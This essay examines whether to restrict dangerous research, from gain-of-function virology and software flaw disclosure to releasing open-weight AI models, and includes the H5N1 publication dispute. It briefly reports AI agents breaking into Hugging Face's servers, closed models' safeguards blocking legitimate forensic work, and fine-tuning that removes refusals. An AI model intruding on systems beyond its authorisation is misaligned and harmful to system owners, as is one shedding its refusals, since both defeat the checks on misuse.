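# Restricting the release of dangerous research, and whether the same reasoning applies to open AI models

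## Viruses, software flaws and model weights: the terms of the debate

Some research findings help people who want to cause harm as well as people who want to prevent it. Suppose a virologist works out which changes would let an animal virus spread among humans. A vaccine maker could use the result to start developing a vaccine before such a virus appears in nature, and health agencies could check farm samples for those changes. An attacker could use the same result to learn which changes to make. The virologist has to decide whether to publish, and journals, funders and governments have to decide how far to leave that decision to her.

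Researchers who find software flaws have faced a similar choice for decades, and AI developers now face one when they decide whether to let anyone download a finished model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe the debate that began in February 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text-writing model. Both sides took their concepts largely from computer security.

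### Dual-use research and gain of function

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose but has results that could also serve a harmful one. The virologist's finding is an example. The University of Central Florida (UCF) tells its staff in *The New Dual Use Research of Concern* that the US definition does not imply malicious intent by whoever proposes the work. Taken literally, the definition covers a great deal of ordinary biology, so the older US rules applied to a narrower class, dual-use research "of concern". According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences DURC*, work belongs to this class if one can reasonably expect it to yield something that others could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health and safety.

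Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent a new or stronger property. Altering a harmless bacterium so that it makes human insulin is literally gain-of-function research, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that the term covers much research that is not high-risk. The dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, such as enabling a bird virus to pass between mammals.

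The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced a 2024 policy in July, defines dangerous gain-of-function research by two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, which include greater transmissibility, a changed range of hosts, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct agent. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The second condition matters because harmless experiments can meet the first. Vaccine developers, for example, have long weakened viruses by adapting them to a different host.

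The policy's drafters included an "information hazard" among those consequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A regulator can therefore worry about what an experiment would teach people, as well as what might escape from the laboratory.

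### Vulnerability, exploit, patch and zero-day

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. For example, an online shop's search box might pass whatever a visitor types to the customer database without checking it. The missing check is the vulnerability. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of it, for instance to copy the customer list. A patch is the change to the shop's software that adds the check.

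"Zero-day" has several meanings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses it for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, who has had zero days to fix it. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, sets out the competing meanings. Some people call a flaw a zero-day while neither the maker nor the public knows about it. Others use the word when the public learns of a flaw before the maker does, or before a fix exists, even if the maker already knew. Two people can therefore agree that a flaw is a zero-day without noticing that they disagree about what happened. In every case, though, users have no patch, because the maker does not know of the flaw or has not yet fixed it.

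CERT/CC sorts out the meanings by describing a flaw's history as the order of six events: the maker learns of the flaw, a patch becomes ready, users install the patch, the public learns of the flaw, someone releases an exploit, and attacks begin. The effect of publication depends heavily on which of the other events have already happened. News of a flaw is harmless once everyone has installed the patch, but news that comes a month before the patch is ready gives attackers a month's start. A patch protects only those who install it, and some users never do. Security specialists call a flaw that will probably stay unpatched a "forever day".

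### Weights, open and closed

The AI models in this debate turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A long list of numbers, called the model's weights, determines the output. Developers set these numbers by training the model on many examples, according to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Anyone with the weights, the necessary software and enough computing power can run the model.

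With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own or a host's computers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. Anthropic's Claude works this way. With an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, anyone can download the weights, run the model privately and alter it. In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, describes an open model as a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

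People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and the training process, so an outsider can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models itself.

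Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent misuse of a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says that closed-model developers rely on a mixture of training, automatic content filters and enforcement of their terms of use. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so every copy includes that training. Filters and monitoring systems usually run on machines that the developer controls, and a developer can ban only users who have accounts with it. Anthropic could close accounts whose users had sought help "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported, because those users were using Anthropic's own service.

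Safeguards also block legitimate users. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models. The models' safeguards flagged the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. As in virology, defensive and harmful work can look the same, so filters often have trouble telling a defender's request from an attacker's.

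Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. It needs far less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. NTIA gives the example of adapting a model to a language or culture that its original training data neglected. People can also use fine-tuning to train a model to stop refusing requests.

### Three meanings of "restricting research"

Restricting a line of research can mean stopping anyone from doing it. The 2026 US policy takes this approach by barring federal money for dangerous gain-of-function experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), presented it as the first explicit prohibition on such work. However, the ban applies only through federal funding, and the policy's drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded experiments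 would take new legislation.

A different demand is that scientists do the work but withhold all or part of the result. In 2011, a US advisory board asked two teams to withhold the methods behind their studies of H5N1 bird flu. How much protection this gives depends on whether the danger lies in the details or in the general idea. A summary of Bostrom's typology on the Effective Altruism Forum, *types of information hazards*, calls these data hazards and idea hazards. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, and a journal can leave it out. An idea hazard creates risk even without a detailed specification, so a paper can still spread it with the methods removed.

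The last option is to share the result with only some people. Security researchers do this under coordinated disclosure, when they tell a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe mention knowledge and tools that circulate only among scientists, and NTIA describes developers giving weights only to vetted researchers.

If nobody does the experiment, the vaccine maker from the opening example has nothing to work with, and neither does the attacker unless he can do the experiment himself. If the virologist does it and tells no one, the vaccine maker still has nothing, and somebody could steal the result from the laboratory. Selective sharing gives her what she needs, provided that someone can tell her from the attacker and that every recipient keeps the result secret. Closed AI models do not fit neatly into any of these three options, because the developer withholds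 the weights but lets the public pay to use the model, and virology papers have no close equivalent.

### Accident and misuse

Biologists use the word biosafety for protection against accidents in dangerous research, and biosecurity for protection against its misuse. The US government defines biosafety as the practices and containment that reduce unintentional exposure or release. It defines biosecurity as control over dangerous agents, and information about them, to prevent theft or misuse.

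Withholding a paper directly addresses only misuse, not accidents. A virus can escape from a laboratory that has published nothing, whereas a malicious reader needs the paper or another source of the same knowledge. Publication does affect accidents indirectly, because a striking result encourages other laboratories to repeat the experiment and any of them could have a leak, but a journal has little control over that. Better containment or fewer experiments would reduce the risk, so the argument about accidents is largely about whether to do the work at all.

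This separation is less clear for AI models, because people use a released model as well as learn from it. Tse and colleagues include both accidents and misuse among the risks that open release changes. A well-meaning user who fine-tunes a model on ordinary data can weaken its safeguards without noticing. A flaw in a popular open model spreads to the products that other companies build on it, and the original developer cannot force those companies to install a corrected version. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control over AI systems because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Misuse remains the main reason people propose restricting release. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their framework to deliberate harm, though they suggest it has some relevance to careless use.

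### Why openness is the default

Anyone who wants to withhold a finding is arguing against what Bostrom calls "a commonly held presumption in favor of knowledge". Scientists have practical reasons for this presumption. Others can check a published result and repeat the experiment if they doubt it. Publication also settles who deserves the credit, which careers and grants depend on. Later researchers can start from the result instead of rediscovering it, which matters most to those who could not have afforded the original research.

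Shevlane and Dafoe also list benefits beyond the laboratory, such as economic growth, better monitoring of what research funding produces, and more civilian involvement in science. Their own calculation covers only security, so it leaves these out, and they warn readers not to treat it as a complete verdict. Publishing research could help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile. People in this debate often overlook this when they show that a release carries some net security risk and conclude that it should be withheld.

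Experience with codes gives security engineers a further reason to distrust secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published an article on military cryptography that listed six requirements for a good cipher. One was that the system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys, and designers should consider everything else public knowledge.

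The opposite approach, called "security through obscurity", relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, argue against it from the history of cryptography, where open analysis has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the original designers missed. Keeping a design secret does not remove its weaknesses, and it leaves fewer well-intentioned people looking for them.

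Advocates of openness sometimes read more into Kerckhoffs than he said. Bellovin made this complaint in a comment preserved on a wiki page, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. He pointed out that Kerckhoffs said only that the system should stay secure if the enemy has a copy, not "publish everything" or "keep everything secret". Kerckhoffs also kept one secret, the key, and wanted it to be easy to change. Petitcolas concludes more generally that a security system should have as few secrets as possible and that those should be easy to replace.

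Kerckhoffs's principle has mixed implications for the virologist. Her result is a poor secret to rely on because it cannot be replaced once it leaks. But Kerckhoffs was addressing people who design the system they defend, and nobody can redesign the human body to withstand an enemy who knows its weaknesses.

### The claim under test

In biology, the presumption in favour of publishing already has exceptions, and the argument for restricting AI models extends them to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes general-purpose models as dual-use too, and releasing a model is hard to undo, much like publishing research. Tse and colleagues observe that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. In July 2026 more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly disputed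 part of their case.

The argument is that if scientists may rightly withhold some findings, developers may rightly withhold the weights of some models. This follows only if weights resemble dangerous findings in the respects that justify withholding those findings. Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers were applying conclusions from the disclosure of software flaws, where openness often helps defenders, to AI, where nobody had shown that it does. A comparison with virology could just as easily mislead in favour of secrecy.

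## How to weigh publishing against withholding

The virologist from the opening example can set out her choice as a calculation. Publishing saves some lives each year, but it also raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Both effects last until another laboratory publishes the same result, because after that everyone has the knowledge whatever she did. The net benefit of publishing, in lives, is therefore

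T × (b − r × H)

Here b is the number of lives that publication saves each year, r is the rise in the yearly probability of a catastrophe, H is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and T is the number of years until somebody else publishes.

Suppose publication saves 10 lives a year and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people. These numbers and the probabilities in the table are invented.

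| Rise in yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Lives saved a year | Net effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 lives lost a year |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10 | none |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 10 | 9 lives saved a year |

She should withhold the paper if the annual chance of such an attack is 1 in 100,000, and publish it if the chance is 1 in 10 million. The decision changes at 1 in a million, and she has no way to measure which side of that figure the true risk is on. Ten years without an attack would hardly help her choose between the two estimates, because such a decade has a probability of 99.99% on the higher estimate and 99.9999% on the lower one.

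Withholding can still be the better choice when she doesn't know which estimate is right. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the expected deaths are about 50 a year, five times the benefit. Even a 10% chance that the pessimistic estimate is right is enough to favour withholding. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. They add that anything that narrows the uncertainty is very valuable.

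People who argue about real experiments seldom make this calculation. According to *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research* (2024), the case for the public health benefits of such work rests mainly on qualitative arguments from specialists. One exception is Jeyapragasan's MIT thesis, *Risk Benefit Assessment of Pandemic Virus Identification* (2024), which assesses testing unknown viruses for their ability to cause a pandemic. The thesis estimates that identifying one such virus could save lives by reducing natural pandemics, but that accidents and misuse would kill substantially more people than it saved. The estimate combines mathematical modelling with expert judgment, so any errors in that judgment affect the result.

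Experts disagree about r. When researchers recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, critics thought the published account made it easier to make smallpox. In *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded that this kind of synthesis was technically hard and would remain so after publication, and that the difficulty would stop some kinds of attacker.

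### If somebody else will find it anyway

If another laboratory will publish a result in three months, withholding it delays its release by only three months, and publishing it now gives the vaccine maker only three extra months. Both benefits are small, because a small T shrinks both sides of the formula equally. The drawbacks of secrecy itself, such as the effort of keeping the secret and the suspicion it arouses, then matter relatively more, and they favour publishing.

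The virologist also has to guess T. The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem in 1939, when he noticed that splitting uranium released more neutrons than it used up, which made a bomb conceivable. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that he correctly assumed scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but still resolved at first to tell no one. Security researchers can at least count how often two people report the same software flaw, but when a biologist finds something alarming and destroys the samples, there is no record of the discovery. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of virologists who did this.

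T also varies between attackers. A state weapons programme might rediscover the result within a year, while a small terrorist group might never do so. Lewis and colleagues conclude that researchers can share easily discovered information widely if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers probably have it or soon will. Publishing even an easy discovery can be risky if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many of them could not have made it themselves.

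In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a genetically altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Readers worried that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Another group at the same institution argued that the result was predictable, which would mean that a competent attacker gained little from the paper. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it had shown that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

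### Publishing cannot be undone

The virologist can withhold her result this year and still publish it next year, but she cannot take it back once she has published it. So waiting can be the better choice even when publishing passes the test above.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she gives the 1 in 100,000 estimate a 5% chance of being right and the 1 in 10 million estimate a 95% chance. Publishing would then cause about 6 expected deaths a year and save 10 people, a net gain of about 4 lives a year, or 40 over the ten years before someone else publishes. If a year's study would reveal which estimate is right, she could wait and publish only if it is the lower one. She would gain nothing in the first year, but publishing after that would save a net 9 lives a year for nine years. Allowing for the 5% chance that she never publishes, waiting gains about 77 lives, nearly twice as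 many as publishing at once.

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what she learns during the year. If the study settles nothing, she has given up about 4 lives and faces the same decision again. A delay can also help if vaccine makers use it to prepare. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a delay with a purpose than for keeping a result secret indefinitely.

Withholding is also less reversible than it seems, because publishing later can't help people who died during the delay, and the secret can leak in the meantime. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late attempt to suppress a finding can draw attention to it, because attackers learn from the public dispute which approach experts fear.

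### What kind of information, and to whom

Bostrom's typology of information hazards helps in estimating r because it separates the ways information can help an attacker. Leaving out details lowers r for a data hazard but may achieve little against an idea hazard. Sometimes it is enough for others to learn that something is possible, as with the atomic bomb, because they then know that their effort to replicate it will not be wasted. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* similarly advises people who find gaps in the screening of synthetic DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, because a practical demonstration may spread more dangerous knowledge than a theoretical warning.

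Bostrom's third category, the attention hazard, covers information that is already public. An attacker has to find a good method among many, and when officials and scientists concentrate on one danger, they shorten that search without revealing any new fact. Lewis and colleagues give two historical cases. Japan took the Geneva ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

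Attention hazards complicate the case for withholding because secrecy attracts attention too. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former spy that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If the virologist's colleagues know that she withdrew a paper for security reasons, her silence may raise r.

The typology has many more entries, including hazards that involve no attacker. Bostrom uses "development hazard" for progress in a field that makes severe accidents or widespread abuse more likely, regardless of who the current rivals are. He does not estimate how common or serious any of the hazards are, or compare them with the benefits of knowledge. He thinks the best response to many of them is to ignore them.

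Lewis and colleagues get closer to a method for estimating r. They start with what a finding adds to widely available information, since a paper that repeats a textbook adds almost nothing. When an attack requires several pieces of knowledge, they consider the hardest ones to discover the most dangerous. Information that substitutes for something attackers lack, such as money or laboratory skill, also deserves more concern. They also advise considering future risks, because a genetic sequence that few people can use today may become much more dangerous when synthesis gets cheaper.

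They also ask how bad the worst realistic outcome would be, which is H in the formula. For the mousepox result, it was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that could threaten civilisation. They contrast this with a supposed new type of botulinum toxin reported in 2013. The worst case there was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, because toxins do not spread from person to person and past weapons programmes struggled to distribute them.

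The toxin's discoverers kept its genetic sequence out of public databases, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin against it was known. As a result, few laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the claims that the toxin was so different from known ones and that existing antitoxins failed against it. Secrecy had delayed the correction of a mistake about the hazard. The formula above omits this harm because it treats r as fixed, when secrecy can also keep people from finding out what r is.

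### The unilateralist's curse

So far, one person has made the decision. In practice several laboratories may have the same result, and any of them can release it. Suppose that releasing it would do more harm than good, and that each holder, judging independently and in good faith, has a probability p of wrongly concluding that release would be good. One holder keeps quiet with probability 1 − p, and all N holders keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one of them releases the result is therefore

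1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5% and there are ten holders, the chance of release is 40%. With fifty holders it is 92%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In their model, each holder's estimate of the value of release equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, each holder has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful release for a beneficial one, and with four holders the chance of a harmful release is about half. This happens even though no holder is selfish or biased towards release, because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to lie further above the truth as the number of holders grows.

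Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was a mistake. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) raised the same question about horsepox, imagining one scientist in 100 who pursues work that the other 99 would leave alone. If each of 100 scientists independently has only a 1% chance of wrongly pursuing such work, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

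### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks each holder of the information to become less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. The obvious way to do this is to share their evidence and reasons. That may resolve the disagreement, but holders do not always know who the others are, and sharing the evidence may spread the dangerous information.

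A holder can also correct for the curse on her own. Her decision changes the outcome only if nobody else would release the result, so she should reconsider her favourable estimate on the assumption that everyone else's is unfavourable. In one version of the model, a single holder should release if her estimate is positive. With two holders, each should release only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it exceeds 1.

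*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that fully rational holders with a favourable impression would release only some of the time. If they always followed their own impressions, each would treat the others' silence as strong evidence against release. But if they all stayed silent for that reason, silence would stop being evidence, and each would have reason to trust their own impression again. With 15 holders whose impressions are right 75% of the time, those with a favourable impression would release about 15% of the time. By the essay's formulas, this cuts the chance that someone releases a harmful result from 99% to about 43%, but it also leaves an 18% chance that nobody releases a beneficial one. A majority vote among the same 15 people would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

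Voting is in the last group of remedies, in which holders keep their own opinions but act on the group's decision, or "comply in action, defy in thought". If ten holders each have a 5% chance of error and release requires a majority, a mistaken release requires at least six of them to be wrong at once, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing laws and conventions, such as the screening of papers that a group of journals adopted after controversial studies in the early 2000s. But relying on national law leaves the same problem between countries, because the country with the most favourable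 view of an experiment will be the most likely to allow it.

It is not obvious who should vote. A vote among virologists would leave out most of the people a pandemic would kill, but a public vote would require revealing the secret. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggested that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, though this relies on the experts guessing well.

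### Objections to the curse

The 40% figure assumes that the ten holders make their errors independently. Scientists in the same field read the same papers and often share teachers, so their errors probably overlap. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a harmful release would be 5%, the same as for one holder. If they formed two groups of five that each thought alike, it would be just under 10%. Overlap therefore makes the curse weaker than the 40% figure suggests. It also makes majority voting a weaker remedy, because ten people who always agree have a 5% chance of voting wrongly, compared with 3 in a million if their errors are independent. The working paper cites a result that majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but a vote within a field cannot correct a mistake that the whole field shares.

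The formula also applies to vetoes. If each of ten people can block a beneficial release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the UN Security Council veto as an example. A paper that needs approval from a laboratory head, a university committee, a funder and a journal faces a similar risk, except that one journal's refusal matters less if another will publish it.

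The model behind the unilateralist's curse supports deferring to the group's typical judgment. People often invoke the curse informally to argue that everyone should hold back if one colleague is alarmed. But deferring to the most cautious person gives each person a veto, which replaces a bias towards release with a bias towards secrecy.

Lone dissenters also brought about much of what people now regard as progress, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful dissenters may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that past societies may have punished dissent so heavily that the unilateralist's curse was a useful counterweight. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, argues that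 punishment and the pull of conformity are still strong, so anyone who asks for restraint should point to a specific harm rather than a general rule.

That is a good reply to using the curse as an all-purpose argument, but it does not settle the case of dangerous pathogens, where people can name a specific harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, makes a more useful distinction between decisions that society can check later and those it can't. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if other chemists would not, because years of trials will catch a bad drug. He thinks the curse matters most where there is no such later check, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. He includes gain-of-function research on flu, which scientists defended with ordinary internal reviews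 and reviewers who shared their priorities, although nobody had designed those tools for a small chance of an enormous disaster.

### Can a tiny probability justify any secret?

Many people worry that in this calculation, however large a paper's benefit, someone can name a harm large enough to outweigh it. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a paper that saves 10 lives a year does more expected harm than good once it raises the yearly probability of that catastrophe by more than 1 in 800 million. Hardly anyone could rule out an increase that small for an ordinary microbiology paper. Philosophers call the general problem "Pascal's mugging". Bostrom accepts part of the premise, holding that risks to humanity's survival can deserve substantial concern even when they are very unlikely.

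One reply is that secrecy also carries a tiny probability of disaster. The virologist's paper might help health agencies stop a natural pandemic. If it had a 1 in 400 million chance each year of preventing one that would kill everyone, publishing would save an expected 20 lives a year, and the comparison would again favour publishing. Lewis and colleagues count nature among the "bad actors" in the case of H5N1 bird flu, because withholding research makes the natural virus harder to monitor, while publishing it helps deliberate misusers. Tiny probabilities therefore do not automatically favour secrecy, but they do not cancel out neatly either, and the virologist must compare two probabilities that she cannot measure.

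Someone deciding whether to publish could ignore any probability of catastrophe below some cut-off, such as 1 in 100,000 a year. This would spare them from considering far-fetched scenarios, but it fails when many people do it. A thousand papers that each add just under 1 in 100,000 would together add about a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, even though each person had treated the risk from their own paper as zero.

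A better test is whether anyone can describe how the paper could lead to harm. Lewis and colleagues ask what the finding adds to public knowledge, which attackers could use it and what else they would still need. The mousepox paper had a describable route to harm, through a known virus and a known vaccine. For most papers nobody can describe one, and then a figure like 1 in 800 million reflects only its author's reluctance to write zero. The test will miss some dangers that nobody has thought of, but secrecy could also have unforeseen dangers.

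The calculation also changes when the decision is about a policy rather than a single paper. Bostrom observes that the best reason for an uncompromising commitment to openness may itself be an information hazard. In this "norm hazard", as he calls it, each convenient exception weakens a fragile habit of truthful reporting. He also cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them and so tend to see publication as a threat. A rule that let officials suppress any paper by asserting a one-in-a-billion risk would give those people great discretion. It would also cause far more than 10 deaths a year, because much of medicine depends on research that such a rule could suppress.

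## Withholding biological findings from publication

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it, and until then nobody knew whether it could spread between mammals. Fouchier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

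### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion by a different kind of experiment and submitted his to *Nature*. NIH had funded both teams. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before they appeared. The board could advise but had no legal authority over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

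In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In Bostrom's terms, it treated the papers as a data hazard. The world would learn that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which the board considered a valuable warning, but not how to make it so. The US health department agreed, passed the request to the authors and editors, and said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

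The board's members explained their recommendation in a January 2012 statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefits of full publication. They acknowledged that the recommendation had no precedent in the life sciences. Earlier that month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days while governments and scientists discussed what to do, but the pause lasted about a year.

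The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva in February, including some from countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers and that full publication was preferable for public health. But they asked that publication wait for a review of laboratory safety and a plan for explaining the research to the public.

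NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The US government accepted both recommendations in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had also tried to control its release through export law.

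### Why the board changed its mind

The board's official explanation was mainly scientific. In January its members believed that one team had made a virus that spread between mammals and remained highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease). By March most of them thought the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce a virus with both properties. Fouchier's revised paper clarified that the airborne viruses had not been lethal to the ferrets, according to *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, a news story from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

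The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from the same revised paper. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), they thought the modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the original strain and the paper gave information someone could misuse in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains.

The two sides also disagreed about the benefits of publishing. The majority had seen unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in the field, and thought knowing the mutations could help health agencies monitor circulating viruses and choose strains for vaccines. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve along other routes, so looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones. They also said existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. Outsiders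 can't fully assess this dispute, because the board also relied on a classified security briefing.

The reversal also had a practical reason. Redaction was meant to include a way to share the details selectively, but nobody had built one. The WHO group had asked who would qualify for access, which organisation would decide, and how recipients in many countries would keep the details confidential, but found no workable answers. Ken Berns, a member of NSABB, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that the board "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international mechanism and no agency would take on the job. Without selective sharing, redaction would have kept the details from health laboratories as well as attackers.

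US policy offered little help in withholding the findings. A 1985 presidential directive allowed scientists to publish the results of fundamental research freely unless the government classified them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes classification as impractical for the H5N1 papers because the teams had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

The votes partly show how much each reason mattered. There was no mechanism for sharing either paper selectively, yet the board was unanimous on one and split on the other, so the danger of the contents must have been decisive for at least the six dissenters. The majority still saw a need for selective sharing. It expected researchers to soon produce findings too risky to publish widely, and urged the government to develop a way to share them quickly.

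Even H in the formula, the number of people a transmissible H5N1 might kill, was in dispute. NSABB's members cited a fatality rate of 59% among confirmed human cases. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the virologist Peter Palese thought this was too high because hospitals count severe cases and miss people with few or no symptoms. Board member Michael Osterholm and his colleague Kelley defended a range of 30% to 80%. A virus might also become more or less deadly as it adapted to humans. But H would be enormous even at a much lower rate. The 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5%.

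### Four other papers

Editors had faced similar decisions before H5N1, and they have faced them since.

| Paper | What it contained | What the journal did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | A genetic change that let the virus kill vaccinated mice | Published it in full | Debate over smallpox, and work on smallpox drugs |
| 1918 flu, 2005 | A reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 pandemic | Published it in full, with NSABB's support | Research into why the virus was so deadly, and continuing criticism of the decision to rebuild it |
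| Botulinum toxin in milk, 2005 | A mathematical model of an attack on the US milk supply | Delayed it for about a month at the US health department's request, then published it in full | The department continued to disagree with publication |
| Horsepox, 2018 | The construction of an extinct relative of smallpox from synthetic DNA | Published it in full | A dispute over whether the paper made smallpox easier to recreate |

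All four papers appeared in full. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* notes that editors have almost always published such papers in full, usually after asking for more about safety and security, and have often added an editorial on the scientific value of the work. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to any of these papers. That is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, for the same reason that the virologist would learn very little about her paper from ten years without an incident.

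The milk paper, by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu, modelled how poisoned milk would reach consumers and which precautions would reduce the number of victims. Unlike the other papers, it described no biological experiment. Dairy companies and regulators could act on the results, much as a software company can fix a flaw. The month's delay gave officials and the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes the journal, time to argue about the paper. But it was too short for the industry to change how it handled milk, so it did little to protect anyone.

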